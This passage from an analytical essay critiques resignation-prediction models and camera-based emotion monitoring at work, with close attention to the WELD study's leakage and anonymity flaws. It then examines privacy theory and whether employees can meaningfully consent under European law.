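The group patterns were more useful. Length of service was the strongest predictor, followed by age and the distance from home to work, with departures jumping among staff who lived more than five miles away. The risk also rose noticeably at eight days of sick leave a year, below the ten days at which the trust starts formal sickness management. For doctors but not nurses, it rose sharply with the number of vacancies in their department. A hospital can respond by recruiting locally or filling vacancies faster, without scoring individual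 staff.

NHS SBS, a company that provides business services to the NHS, reports a very different result using similar data. It says its model for Medway, another hospital trust, predicts with 95% accuracy which employees are at increased risk of leaving. The inputs include salary, time in the current role, distance to work, and "personal circumstances" such as recorded stress or special leave.

Medway's model may be better than Ashford's, but the accuracy claim has the same problem as IBM's. Turnover among Medway's nurses was 14% a year, so predicting that every nurse would stay would be 86% accurate over a year and about 93% accurate over six months. NHS SBS doesn't specify the period its figure covers, saying only "a given period". It also describes refining the model until it reached 95% against real data. If the analysts kept adjusting the model and checking it against the same records,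 those records were no longer an independent test.

NHS SBS gives the example of a nurse with a "75% flight risk". If that score is well calibrated, about three-quarters of the nurses who receive it will leave. Neither accuracy nor AUC measures calibration. The Ashford model was poorly calibrated, since it flagged nearly 300 people per 1,000 when only 110 left.

A newer NHS tool, which won a national prize in June 2026, estimates each staff member's likelihood of resigning and lists the factors behind the score so that managers can step in early. The University of Reading built it with the Royal Berkshire NHS Foundation Trust, which has around 7,500 staff, according to the university's *Tool predicting NHS staff resignations scoops top AI prize* (2026). The trust's managers had often learned about retention problems only after staff had decided to leave.

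The judges praised the tool's "predictive accuracy" and documentation, according to The AI Summit London's *The National AI Awards* (2026), but neither that page nor the university's announcement gives an accuracy figure. If the tool were only as good as Ashford's, and turnover were the same, it would flag about 410 people who were going to leave and 1,800 who were going to stay. It may well be better, particularly if it uses more data, but outsiders can't tell whether it is.

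Shixuan Wang, who worked on the tool, says it shows managers why someone might leave. That is a strong claim, because explanations of this kind usually only divide a person's score among the inputs. For example, a nurse's report might list her 12-mile commute as the main factor because people with long commutes leave more often, even if she is leaving because of a bullying colleague, who is not in the data. Milsom and colleagues also divided scores this way, and they say their work does not suggest machine learning can predict individuals' reasons for leaving.

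### Public career profiles

Liu and Ge worked from the public profiles of 87,070 people in the US technology sector, collected from a professional networking site in March 2017, and the published accounts of the 753 companies where those people had worked. They used no internal records, so anyone with the profiles could build such a model, including a recruiter or a rival firm. Liu and Ge present it partly as a way for recruiters to find people who are ready to move.

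They used each profile to build a month-by-month history of the person's education, job titles, past moves and time in the current job. They also guessed the person's gender from the first name, then added two influences that most earlier models had left out.

The first is competition from other employers. Liu and Ge built a network of companies linked by how many people had moved between them, and treated firms that exchange many workers as competitors. They then gave the model the size, hiring and finances of each company's ten closest competitors. If those competitors are growing fast, an employee probably has more offers to choose from.

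Departing colleagues can also encourage people to leave, either by weakening their confidence in the company or by showing that better jobs are available. Liu and Ge measured this by looking at recent leavers whose job titles resembled the employee's. This is a rough substitute for friendship, since profiles don't show who is friends with whom. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, then combined all this information over time. Liu and Ge report that both influences improved the predictions.

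On the six-month test, the model's AUC was 0.704, barely above the 0.696 of gradient-boosted trees, a much simpler method. The gain was larger among the people with the highest scores. Of the model's top 30, 24 left (80%), compared with 16 of the top 30 for gradient-boosted trees. Of its top 100, 64 left, compared with 43.

Since only 7% of the whole group left, 80% is impressive. But it applies only to the top 30 of 82,862 people, and the other 5,807 leavers were further down the list. That hardly matters to a recruiter who wants a few good prospects from a whole industry. For an employer with 1,000 staff, though, the same proportion would be about a third of one person. To identify a useful number of its leavers, it would have to go much further down the list, where the model is less reliable.

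The profiles also make it hard to tell why someone changed jobs. Someone who loses her job and finds another can look the same as someone who resigns for a better offer. The test dates from 2016, so the model may not do as well in today's job market.

### Emails, calendars and job sites

Metadata are facts about a message or meeting other than its content, such as who sent an email, to whom and when. An employee who plans to leave in March might stop accepting invitations for April or write to fewer colleagues. These signs could appear within days, whereas pay and length of service change slowly. But an employee who is about to start parental leave, or whose project is ending, may do the same.

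Some employers have tracked visits to job sites, in one case with software from the Chinese company Sangfor. Such a visit is a more direct sign that someone may leave, but it is still ambiguous. People also look at job advertisements to check their salary, to help a partner or because their own team is hiring. Those who are serious about leaving may use their own phones, in which case the software would mostly detect people who are careless or just curious.

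Neither the Ashford test nor Liu and Ge's used email, calendar or browsing data, so their results don't show how much such data would improve predictions. An employer could test this by fitting one model to personnel records alone and another to the same records plus this data, then comparing how well they predict the same later departures. Emotion scores should be tested the same way.

### Emotion scores: the WELD reversal

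The first version of WELD, from October 2025, reported that a random forest correctly classified all 36 people in the study, 20 who had left the office and 16 who had stayed, for an AUC of 1.0. The inputs were 32 measures of emotion, such as volatility and the share of time in which fear or anger was the top category, along with job role, tenure and the number of camera records. Sun concluded that emotional distress comes before resignation and that software can detect it months ahead.

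Sun calculated the measures from each person's entire record, which caused data leakage because the records of people who left stop at their departure. The model could identify many of the leavers from their final tenure and record count, which a manager would not have had when a warning was still useful.

Removing tenure and the record count might not fix the problem, because the emotion measures can also reflect when and for how long the cameras recorded someone. Volatility calculated from 60 readings is much less stable than volatility from 100,000. Because the scores shifted between the V2 and V3 recordings, people who left before the change would have different averages from people who stayed through it, even if they all felt the same.

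As a precaution, Sun ran a second test in which the model learned from 37 people and predicted the remaining one, repeating this for each person. This stops the model from memorising the person it has to predict, but leavers' data still run to the day they left. The reported mean AUC of 0.98 is also hard to interpret, because an AUC compares leavers with stayers and each round tested only one person.

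The claim that software can give early warning has a similar flaw. Sun reported accuracy above 90% using data from three months before employees left, and above 95% using data from the last month. But an analyst can select that data only if they already know when the employee left, which is what a manager is trying to predict.

Another possible reason the task was so easy is that every intern in the 2025 figures left. Sun gives a turnover rate of 40.7% among the 27 full-time staff, which is 11 people, so the other nine leavers must have been interns, and the 16 people who stayed were all full-time. Internships are meant to end, and a model that only recognised interns would have identified nearly half of the leavers without flagging anyone who stayed.

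In September 2026, Sun published a heavily revised version with a much fairer test. It uses only the first 30 active days of 27 people, 14 of whom later left, so everyone's data cover the same number of days and the model no longer uses the end of anyone's record. The AUC fell to 0.79. The new version reports the earlier result as a "pilot" AUC of 0.99, but the 2025 text gives 1.0.

The AUC of 0.79 is higher than the results from Ashford or from public profiles, but it is based on only 14 leavers and 13 stayers. A standard formula puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly 0.62 to 0.96, so the model might be very good or worse than one based on ordinary personnel records.

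The concordance index, which takes account of when people left, was only 0.52, almost the same as guessing. The AUC could still be 0.79 because the two measures treat some pairs of people differently. Suppose Hao was in the office when the recording began and left after 20 months, while Lin joined in January 2024 and was still there when the recording ended four months later. The AUC counts Hao as a leaver and Lin as a stayer, so it goes up if the model gives Hao the higher score. The concordance index leaves this pair out because nobody knows whether Lin will also leave within 20 months. If people who arrived early had different emotion scores from people who arrived late, for any reason, the model could do well on pairs like this without detecting anything about their wish to leave.

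Sun also identifies tenure as a confounder, meaning that it is related to both the emotion scores and the departures. Long-serving employees tend to stay, as they did at Ashford. If their faces also score differently, perhaps because they are older or have more senior jobs, the emotion scores may just be an indirect measure of length of service, which the company could have looked up in its personnel files.

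Even the departures are partly guesswork, because they are inferred from absences in the camera record. In the 2025 version, Sun inferred departure dates from gaps of more than 30 days. Company records were available for 18 of the 20 leavers, and the inferred dates were within a week of the recorded ones for 17 of them. The 2026 version requires more than 90 days off camera. This rule is stricter, but it could still count someone who is on maternity leave, works from home or has moved to a desk outside the cameras' view. It also doesn't distinguish resignations from dismissals, which a tool for predicting resignations has to do.

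The two versions report different changes in employees' facial expressions before they leave. In the first, leavers showed more fear and anger and less happiness, and their emotions worsened fastest in the last month. In one example, an employee's valence fell by 0.015 a month for the four months before leaving. The total fall of 0.06 is smaller than the error that an inflated anger score could produce. In the 2026 version, joyful days are over-represented in the last month, so an employer looking for the negative emotions described in the first version would have missed the leavers who looked happy. The joyful days might be chance in so small a group, or people may cheer up once they have accepted another job and have only a few weeks left.

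## What does an emotion record reveal about an employee?

An employer can learn very little from a single emotion score, but months of dated scores show when an employee's apparent mood changed, and the employer can compare those changes with what else was happening at the time. From such a record, an employer might infer depression, a pregnancy, conflict at home or a planned departure. Many of these inferences will be wrong, but they can hurt the employee as much as correct ones.

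### Why a long record is more intrusive

A single emotion score reveals little about an employee. If a camera scores Mei's face as sad, she may have had bad news or be reading a dull spreadsheet. After six months, though, her employer knows her usual scores and can see that her mood scores fell in March and stayed low for nine weeks, which looks like depression. If her "disgust" scores rise in the mornings and she leaves early for an appointment every four weeks, a manager may suspect that she is pregnant. If her mood scores dip after each phone call from her husband, the manager may suspect trouble at home.

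WELD has no medical records to check such guesses against. In the first version, Sun acknowledges that the system cannot separate feelings about work from family stress or health worries, so the scores are a poor measure of how people feel about their jobs. It also means the company collects some information about its employees' home lives, even if it only wants to know about work.

A long record also lets an analyst turn passing expressions into a description of someone's character. In the 2026 version, Sun used a statistical model to sort each person's days into six recurring states, including "Hostile" and "Joyful". The average "Hostile" spell lasted 18.5 days, and one chart ranks participants by the share of time they spent in that state. The software can mistake a stern face for an angry one, so an even-tempered employee with heavy eyebrows could rank among the most hostile people in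 the office.

Analysts can also use the scores to guess about relationships between colleagues. Sun tested whether one person's mood helped predict a colleague's mood a day or more later, beyond what the colleague's own past mood predicted. Eight of the 296 pairs passed, and the strongest link ran from participant P02 to P14. A second method found 24 links, none of which matched the first eight. A manager who saw only the first result might conclude that P02 was upsetting P14 and move one of them to another team.

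If an inference is right, the employer learns something the employee had chosen not to share. If it is wrong, she may still lose a promotion over it, and she can't correct a mistake she doesn't know about. Even if she finds out, she may have to give up more privacy to correct it. To show that she isn't depressed, for example, she might have to tell her manager about a thyroid condition that makes her look tired.

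### When a security camera feeds a personnel file

Mei's face is not a secret, so it is hard to explain what is wrong here if privacy means secrecy. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposes instead that privacy requires information to flow according to the norms of the setting where it arose. For example, a doctor may pass a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's boss.

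Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information with five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, such as consent, confidentiality or a warrant. Two uses of the same office camera can differ in these parameters.

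| Parameter | Security footage | Emotion record |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anyone in the office | Each employee |
| Sender | The camera system | The camera system and emotion software |
| Recipient | Security staff | Personnel department |
| Type of information | Who was there and what they did | Inferred mood and resignation risk |
| Transmission principle | Staff look after a theft or accident | Software scores everyone all day |

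A new flow of information that breaches the usual norms is suspect but may still be justified, since some new uses of information are beneficial. Nissenbaum then asks who gains and who loses, which ethical and political values are at stake, and whether the flow serves the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of healthcare. Similarly, employees who think a camera is being used to assess their mood may hide their distress, even from a manager who could lighten their workload.

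The headbands that warn of fatigue in a mine could pass the same test. An alert that goes only to the driver and the shift supervisor serves their shared aim of avoiding a crash. Storing the alerts for the driver's next pay review would be much harder to defend.

WELD shows how function creep can happen in stages. The company installed the cameras for security, then used them for a wellbeing programme. According to the 2026 version, a yearly notice told staff that the company could also use the data for "internal management" and anonymised research. Sun then used the scores to model who would leave. These later uses were far from the cameras' original security purpose, though the notice means they were not necessarily covert.

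Function creep can happen without changing who receives the information. Suppose a personnel department collects mood scores to offer counselling, and a year later uses them to choose whom to make redundant. The department still holds the same scores about the same people, so the five parameters of contextual integrity may not capture what went wrong. Anupam Datta, who has worked on formal versions of the theory, has urged adding a parameter for how information is used, and Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded.

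Nissenbaum also considers information that a company infers. The retailer Target, for example, analysed customers' purchases to identify those who were pregnant. Nissenbaum argues that the norms for pregnancy should also restrict the use of data that would reveal it, such as purchases of vitamins and toiletries. Companies tend to assume instead that if they can hold the purchase records, they can also hold whatever they infer from them. By Nissenbaum's reasoning, if a manager shouldn't ask Mei whether she is pregnant, the company shouldn't try to find out by analysing her face.

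### Don't managers read faces anyway?

Defenders of the software can point out that good managers notice when someone looks miserable, and that few people would call this an invasion of privacy. On this view, the software only does the same thing more consistently.

Nissenbaum answers a similar argument about cameras in public places by saying that a camera removes reciprocity, because people can no longer see who is watching them. When a manager glances at Mei, she can see him looking and can explain herself or go for a walk. Nissenbaum also argues that ten people each seeing your shopping once is different from one party recording it every time. Mei's colleagues each see a few moments of her week, politely ignore some of them and forget most of the rest.

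These replies are convincing, but they are mainly objections to keeping a record, with or without software. A manager who wrote down Mei's expression every ten minutes for two years would also invade her privacy. A program that showed Mei her own score and then deleted it would avoid most of the problem.

A harder version of the objection is about inference. If a manager knows that Mei has stopped drinking wine and has a medical appointment every month, he hardly wrongs her by realising that she may be pregnant, so it isn't obvious why it would be worse for software to reach the same conclusion from data the company legitimately holds. One difference is that people often can't help drawing a conclusion, whereas a company chooses to buy the software, run it on everyone and store the results. The manager can also keep the thought to himself, but anyone who opens the file can see a stored score.

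### Criticisms of contextual integrity

Contextual integrity starts with a presumption in favour of existing norms. *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (van de Poel, 2022) argues that this can be a problem when technology raises new moral questions. If most offices scored faces by 2035, new recruits would expect it, and the practice would no longer breach any norm. Nissenbaum accepts that established practices may simply be the ones that powerful people prefer, and she relies on the theory's later questions about interests, values and purposes to expose this.

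Answering those questions takes a lot of judgement. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, argues that if courts adopted contextual integrity, its vagueness would favour companies, which can afford better lawyers and appear in court more often. For a new technology, a judge would have to find an older practice that resembles it. An employer would presumably compare emotion software to an attentive manager, while an employee would compare it to a lie detector. The theory doesn't clearly show which comparison is right. Diamantis's criticism is about how the theory would work as law, and the theory could still help a company decide what not to build.

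Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025), in *What's Privacy Good for?*, propose analysing privacy by starting with harms. They asked 400 college and university students about 14 possible harms from AI that infers personal data, including emotional state, to predict course dropouts or choose job candidates. When the data concerned demographics or personality, students expected harms such as stereotyping and discrimination but were much less likely to see the data as inherently private. This supports the view that people can object to how a company uses information without thinking of it as secret.

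Gajavalli and colleagues also argue that contextual integrity can't deal with inferred data. This claim seems too strong, given Nissenbaum's argument about pregnancy and vitamins. She concedes that the theory has a gap for raw signals that have no meaning by themselves, such as mouse clicks. An eyebrow movement may be such a signal, but once software labels it "angry", it is information about a person and the theory applies.

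### What WELD gave away about its participants

WELD identifies participants by code numbers such as P02, which protect them only if nobody can work out who is who. The first version describes a file listing each person's job role, employment status and personality as rated by managers. It names 21 specific job titles among 38 people. Having at least two people in each title would require at least 42 people, four more than there were, so at least four people held a title that no one else did.

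The same result follows from a little algebra. If *u* titles have one holder each, the other 21 − *u* have at least two each, so:

u + 2 × (21 − u) ≤ 38, which gives u ≥ 4

The real number could easily be higher. If ten people shared one title, the other 28 would have 20 titles between them, and at least 12 of them would have a title no one else had. Anyone who knew the office could use those titles to find their rows.

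Sun claimed that every participant shared their combination of role category, employment status and period of coverage with at least two others. This can't be true of the specific titles, since 21 titles with three holders each would require 63 people. The first version also included a promise to suppress role groups of fewer than three, but it gave the average for two sales staff. If that average were −0.10 and one of them knew her own score was −0.02, she could work out that her colleague's was −0.18.

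The first version also printed managers' remarks about participants P002, P006, P011 and P016. A manager who recognised a remark would know which employee it described, and could then look up everything else under that participant's number. The paper had a placeholder instead of a download link, so Sun may never have released the data files, but the remarks were in the paper itself.

The 2026 version is much more careful, removing job roles and limiting the public files to five people for 14 days each. Other researchers must apply to a committee and promise not to identify anyone. However, one table in the paper contradicts these limits by listing hourly scores for all 49 participants as public.

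To test whether someone could identify the participants, Sun used k-anonymity, a standard under which each person shares their identifying details with at least *k* − 1 others. Sun reports a smallest group of eight, but that group contains eight readings from one person, because Sun grouped the readings by participant number, month, hour of the day, and weekday or weekend. One group might be all of P17's readings at 10 a.m. on weekdays in March 2023. Since every group contains only one person, the figure provides no evidence of anonymity.

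A proper test would start with what a colleague might know, such as when someone joined, went on holiday and left. The daily file shows when each number appears. If only one number starts in September, is missing for two weeks in December and ends in February, a colleague who remembers those dates can find that person's scores.

Sun simulated an attack by someone with a participant's attendance records, and reported that it did no better than chance. But the simulated attacker compared those records with the average mood of the whole group, when the obvious method is to compare them with the dates for each number. The paper also gives two different results for the simulation. In one, the attacker succeeded 6.4% of the time, against 10.2% for chance. Over 10,000 attempts, that gap is much too large to call "indistinguishable from chance", as Sun does.

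Sun calls the participant numbers random, but P01 to P12 are the 12 people with the most records, so a low number may suggest that someone spent a lot of time at their desk. The largest record count is 187,933 in both versions of the files. Anyone with both versions could use that count to match the participant across them and recover the job title that Sun later removed.

### What technical safeguards protect

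On-device processing means that a camera, phone or local computer calculates the score, so the images don't have to leave it. In WELD, the video stayed on the company's own network. This protects employees if a hacker breaks into an outside vendor's servers, but it doesn't stop their employer from seeing the scores. Federated learning, which Sun recommends, trains a shared model without collecting everyone's raw data in one place, but the finished model can still score Mei.

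Deletion helps most when it applies to the scores. Under the 2026 version, the company deletes video after 30 days and face images after 90, but can keep individual scores for up to five years after the project ends. So if Mei disputes an "angry" score from last spring, the video that might have shown her squinting at the screen is gone. If the company deleted the scores after two weeks, nobody could use them to trace a nine-week decline, unless a manager had saved the weekly summaries.

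Excluding data from an analysis does not delete it. Sun excluded new recruits' first four weeks to protect them while their jobs were least secure, then repeated some of the analyses with those weeks included, so someone had evidently kept the records.

An employer can also show managers only team averages and set a minimum group size. This hides individual scores fairly well in a department of 200, but a manager can often work them out in a small team. Suppose a team of five has an average valence of −0.10, and the average of the other four is −0.02 when Mei goes on leave. If the other four scores haven't changed, hers must have been about −0.42. A minimum group size of four would allow both reports. A minimum of five would block the second, but the manager could do the same calculation with a team of six.

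A minimum group size also fails if a few people supply most of the data. In WELD, three people account for more than half of the records, so an average of all the records would mostly reflect those three. The employer should first average each person's records and then average the results.

Adding random noise to the averages makes such calculations harder. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) discusses the best-known formal version, differential privacy, which adds enough noise to obscure any one person's data. Valence runs from −1 to +1, so one person can change the average of a five-person team by up to 0.4. With a standard method and a common privacy setting (ε = 1), the typical error would also be 0.4, more than six times the gap between weekdays and weekends in the 2026 version of WELD. For 500 people, it would be 0.004. The method therefore suits large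 companies but would make a small team's average almost useless.

Differential privacy also doesn't protect people from the model's predictions. Gajavalli and colleagues point out that a company can train a model with differential privacy and still use it to infer secrets about job candidates. Differential privacy could hide whose past records were used to train a resignation model, but the model could still give Mei a high score.

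The strongest protection is to let workers hold their own data. If Mei's wristband sends her stress readings only to her own phone, she can notice a bad month and decide whether to tell anyone. Her employer can't search the readings or use them to predict whether she will resign. This fails if the company owns the phone and can read its contents. The company can also ask her to share the readings, and if the rest of her team has already agreed, refusing may look like a sign that something is wrong.

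## Can employees freely consent to emotion monitoring?

Employees could freely consent to emotion monitoring if refusing had no bad consequences for them, but most have good reason to fear that it would. European regulators therefore consider employee consent rarely valid. Covert monitoring rules out consent entirely, since nobody can consent to something they don't know about.

### What valid consent requires

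Consent can make an act acceptable that would otherwise wrong someone. A patient's consent, for example, makes surgery treatment rather than assault. Consent has this effect only if the person has and understands the relevant information and is free to refuse or to withdraw later.

An employer can tell Mei that a program will score her voice for stress, but not everything else the recordings might reveal. Suppose she agrees in 2026, and two years later a new model finds signs of early dementia in the same recordings. Nobody could have warned her when she signed, because the model didn't exist. Even if the form had covered "any future analysis", Mei wouldn't have known that she was agreeing to a test for dementia.

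Informed consent is harder to give for emotion monitoring than for an operation. A patient does not know every consequence of an operation but knows roughly what kinds of harm to expect, and the operation ends, whereas an employer can analyse stored recordings with every new model. Employers can reduce the problem by asking for consent again before each new use and by deleting old recordings.

Mei may also read the whole form and still misunderstand it. If it promises a "mood score", she will probably assume the software measures her mood, when it mostly predicts how other people would label her voice or face. An employer could ask staff a few questions before they sign, such as whether their manager can see the score, and rewrite the form if many get them wrong.

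### Why it is hard to refuse

Most employees depend on their wages, and in the United States many also get health insurance through work. So when an employer asks them to consent to monitoring, they have to consider how refusing might affect their next pay review as well as whether they mind being monitored. Refusing is fairly safe for an engineer with savings and three job offers, but probably not for a worker whose visa depends on her job.

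This pressure exists even if the employer never threatens anyone. Suppose a company promises not to penalise employees who refuse monitoring, and keeps its promise. Mei refuses, and a year later a colleague gets the promotion she wanted. The colleague may have deserved it, but Mei can't be sure her refusal didn't count against her, and neither can the people deciding whether to refuse next year.

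One objection is that this argument would invalidate all employment contracts, since people also need wages when they sign those, and few would accept that conclusion. But societies don't rely on consent alone for employment contracts either. They set minimum wages and safety standards because people who need work will accept bad terms. A programmer can also write code without anyone scoring her facial expressions, so an employer who insists on it is using her need for a job to get something the job doesn't require. The objection is stronger for fatigue sensors in a mine, where the monitoring is closely tied to the work.

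Refusing can also make an employee look suspicious. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 employees, 100 are planning to leave. Half of them refuse emotion monitoring, and so do 10% of the other 900. Of the 140 refusers, 50 (36%) are planning to leave, compared with 10% of all staff. A manager might therefore treat refusal as a warning sign, although 90 of them refused for unrelated reasons, such as disliking cameras.

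Contented employees may then sign up to avoid suspicion. If only 30 of them still refuse, 50 of the 80 refusers (63%) are planning to leave, which makes refusing even riskier. Nearly everyone could end up agreeing to a programme that few of them want.

Withdrawing consent later creates the same suspicion, and the timing also draws attention. If Mei withdraws in March, her manager may wonder what happened that month. Withdrawal also doesn't fully undo the monitoring. The company can delete her scores, but her manager may remember them, and a model trained on them may still be in use.

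### What workers told Chowdhary and colleagues

For *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (2023), Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues interviewed 15 people from ten organisations in the United States, Britain, Canada and India. They held six sessions of about 90 minutes each, five with groups and one with a single participant because of a late schedule change. The researchers did the work at Microsoft Research, whose parent company has its own interest in workplace software.

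Participants in one study were asked to imagine that their employer had introduced Amellio, a fictional app that collects data from a work device and a wearable sensor and tells workers about their wellbeing. Workers don't have to use it, but managers encourage them to.

The discussions used FRIES, a model of sexual consent from Planned Parenthood, a US reproductive health organisation. Under this model, consent must be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. "Specific" means that agreeing to one thing does not mean agreeing to another. Some participants thought enthusiasm was too much to ask, since people often trade data for a useful service without being keen to. Chowdhary and colleagues add that enthusiasm is hard to judge at work, where a manager's encouragement can feel like pressure.

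Participants doubted that employers would put workers' interests first. One had been required to install software that prompted breaks from typing, but could not imagine an employer telling stressed staff to use their unlimited holiday. Another said that even if the company couldn't read Amellio's data, it could still see who opened the app.

The researchers also showed participants some possible remedies, including a meeting with a manager and one of Amellio's developers to discuss concerns. One participant compared this to "outing yourself as someone with concerns". Another, who is autistic, would not raise certain concerns with a manager because doing so might reveal the diagnosis. Workers could therefore have to disclose personal information in a meeting meant to give them more control over it.

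The design of the technology caused further problems. On Amellio's original form, workers had to accept all the data collection or none of it. Participants preferred a redesigned form that let workers choose which data to share, but people who had built such systems doubted that this would always work, since an app can't report on someone's sleep without sleep data. Participants also complained that services ask for consent once, at the start, and give users no easy way to review it later.

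The participants' own proposals included:

- an opt-in system with no penalty for refusing, in which managers do not know who has joined;
- separate permission for each function, with time to think and regular reminders to review the choice;
- a clear account of who receives the data, and a way to have them erased after leaving the company;
- questions handled by a mentor who is not the worker's supervisor, and oversight by an outside body.

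They saw drawbacks in some of these ideas. People who receive too many consent requests stop reading them, as many do with cookie notices. One participant suggested that the employer could offer workers $500 to spend on their health without asking how they spent it. This would avoid the consent problem.

Chowdhary and colleagues did not test whether any of the proposals work. Their participants were highly educated, mostly worked in technology, and were all white or Asian. Warehouse workers on short contracts would probably find it harder to refuse monitoring, so the study may understate the pressure on less secure workers. It identifies obstacles to consent well, but its sample of 15 people is too small to show how common they are.

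### The European rule and its exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. According to Recital 43, part of the law's explanatory preamble, consent should not be a valid legal ground where there is a "clear imbalance" between a person and the organisation using their data. Its example is a public authority, but regulators apply the same reasoning to employers.

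The Article 29 Working Party, the EU's advisory body on data protection until 2018, concluded in its *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* that employees are "almost never" in a position to give, refuse or withdraw consent freely, because they depend on their employer. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, took the same view in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). The Board considers it unlikely that an employee could respond freely when an employer asks for consent to turn on workplace cameras.

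The EDPB allows exceptions if refusing has no adverse consequences. For example, an employer might ask the people who sit in part of an office for permission to let a crew film there. Anyone who refuses gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until the filming ends. The filming is brief, and the employer has little reason to care who agrees. But emotion monitoring can last for years, and an employer who wants to predict resignations has a strong interest in who refuses.

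The Article 29 Working Party worded its exception more strictly, requiring that no consequences of any kind follow from accepting or refusing. A gift voucher for joining would fail that test. It might pass the EDPB's, which permits some incentives if the employer can show that consent was still free. The EDPB gives the example of a shopper who withdraws consent and still gets general discounts, and it does not count the loss of personalised ones as harm. By analogy, an employee who leaves a wellbeing programme could lose its personalised advice but should not lose pay.

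The EDPB also requires separate consent for each purpose, partly to prevent function creep. An employer that collects mood scores for counselling with employees' consent needs new consent, or another legal ground, to use them to predict resignations. Silence, pre-ticked boxes and opt-out boxes do not count as consent.

An employer without valid consent may still be able to monitor on other legal grounds, such as its "legitimate interests", provided that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. The consent rule stops employers from relying on a signature obtained under pressure, but it can also lead them to monitor without asking for consent.

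WP29 called automated monitoring of workers' facial expressions disproportionate and generally unlawful. The EU's AI Act has since banned emotion inference at work. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* lists only medical and safety reasons as exceptions, so an employee's consent doesn't lift the ban.

### What WELD's participants agreed to

The two versions of WELD give different accounts of consent. In the 2025 version, Sun writes that staff consented to video monitoring as part of the company's security procedures and to research on de-identified emotion data. They could opt out of the research at any time without consequences for their jobs. But the monitoring was part of "routine workplace operations", so opting out would have kept an employee's scores out of the study but would not have stopped the monitoring.

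The study may also have gone beyond what staff agreed to. According to the 2025 version, the consent process emphasised that the research would use only emotion probabilities and that nobody would keep identifiable footage. Yet the same version mentions original video stored on encrypted servers. The study also combined the emotion scores with personnel records and managers' ratings of employees' personalities.

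Sun presents the use of existing cameras as an advantage because people behave differently when they take part in data collection. Existing cameras may well capture more natural expressions, but this works best when staff forget about the monitoring. Meaningful consent requires them to remember it and to reconsider from time to time whether they agree to it.

The 2026 version describes a wellbeing programme with yearly consent forms that employees could revoke. This is clearly better than disclosing a policy only at hiring, because it lets staff reconsider each year. But the permission for "internal management" could cover anything from desk allocation to redundancies. If one signature covered both internal management and the wellbeing programme, it would fail the EDPB's requirement for separate consent, though the company was in China and subject to different law.

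Both versions cover the same office and nearly the same period, so at least one account must be incomplete. Sun acknowledges in both that unequal power may have compromised consent. The 2025 version also reports that nobody complained, but this is weak evidence that staff were content, since someone afraid to refuse will probably also be afraid to complain.

Both versions also cite existing workplace monitoring as a reason for exempting the study from ethics review. The idea behind such exemptions is sensible. If a hospital already holds patients' records, a study of anonymised copies may add little risk, and a full review could waste everyone's time.

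But the same reasoning, applied to employers, lets both the monitoring and the research avoid review. A company can start scoring its staff's faces without asking a research ethics committee, because the scoring is a business activity. A researcher can then ask to study the scores without a full review, because the company was already collecting them. No independent body has to consider whether the staff could refuse. Further monitoring by the company would also make more research eligible for exemption.

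The WELD research also added risks by modelling who would leave and publishing details that could identify participants. A better test is whether a committee would have approved the monitoring if the researcher had set it up.

### Opt-in programmes without manager access

One reply to these objections is that employers could offer a real choice. Monitoring would be off by default, someone outside the company would run it, and managers would see neither the scores nor the list of participants. This would remove much of the pressure to take part, because managers wouldn't know whom to punish for refusing.

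Some evidence suggests that workers care a great deal about who can see the data. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) reports discussions about robots designed to support people's wellbeing. Participants in one group said they would refuse to use one if their employer could see what it recorded. People also worried that an employer seeking a "gold standard" for staff wellbeing might require them to use one, and that they would then have to act as though they were well. They were more inclined to trust a healthcare provider. The discussions were about a possible product, so they don't show what people would do if their employer offered one.

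Using an outside provider does not solve every problem. The Article 29 Working Party said that collecting employees' health data through a third party would be unlawful even if the employer received only general trends. Colleagues may also notice who wears the company wristband.

Shared sensors are even harder to make optional. A ceiling camera has to recognise the face of an employee who has refused monitoring in order to exclude her from scoring, so it still processes her biometric data. A call-centre program that analyses conversations may also record a colleague or customer who never agreed.

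An employer who wants individual resignation scores also has little reason to offer this kind of programme. The people meant to act on the scores would not see them, and employees planning to leave might be the least likely to join.

### Data that workers control

Alternatively, the results could stay on the worker's own device. The Article 29 Working Party gives the example of an employer who hands out fitness trackers as a gift. Only the employee should be able to see the resulting health data, and any transfer to the manufacturer is a matter between that company and the employee.

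*TrustmeWatcher* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system from universities and research institutes in Switzerland and Slovenia. It estimates states such as stress, tiredness and engagement from which applications a person uses and how they use the keyboard and mouse. The trained model runs on the user's device, and the user can pause the camera and eye tracker at any time. Yu and colleagues present this as a way to make consent an ongoing choice instead of one made at installation.

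The pause button gives users less control than it might seem to, because the model makes its estimates from the computer log, not the camera or eye tracker. A worker who paused both sensors after an upsetting phone call could still get a stress score based on how she used her computer during the next hour.

The benefit to workers is also modest so far. Yu and colleagues trained and tested the model on records from 17 people, collected between July 2025 and March 2026. On a scale from 0 to 6, its mean squared error was 0.78, compared with 0.85 for a method that predicted each person's usual score. A worker should know that the improvement is only about 8% when she decides whether to accept a detailed log of her computer use. The researchers have not yet studied how people use the privacy controls, and research volunteers may feel freer to press pause than employees whose manager is watching.

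Workers already exercise some control by choosing where to talk about their feelings. *Cyber Exodus* (2026), a study of burnout among cybersecurity professionals, examines posts in online communities, where people write because these communities are separate from their employment. The study opposes employers using its methods on their staff. An employer who scanned the posts could not claim that workers had consented merely because the posts were public, and once workers found out, they would probably stop writing so openly.

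### Agreement through unions and works councils

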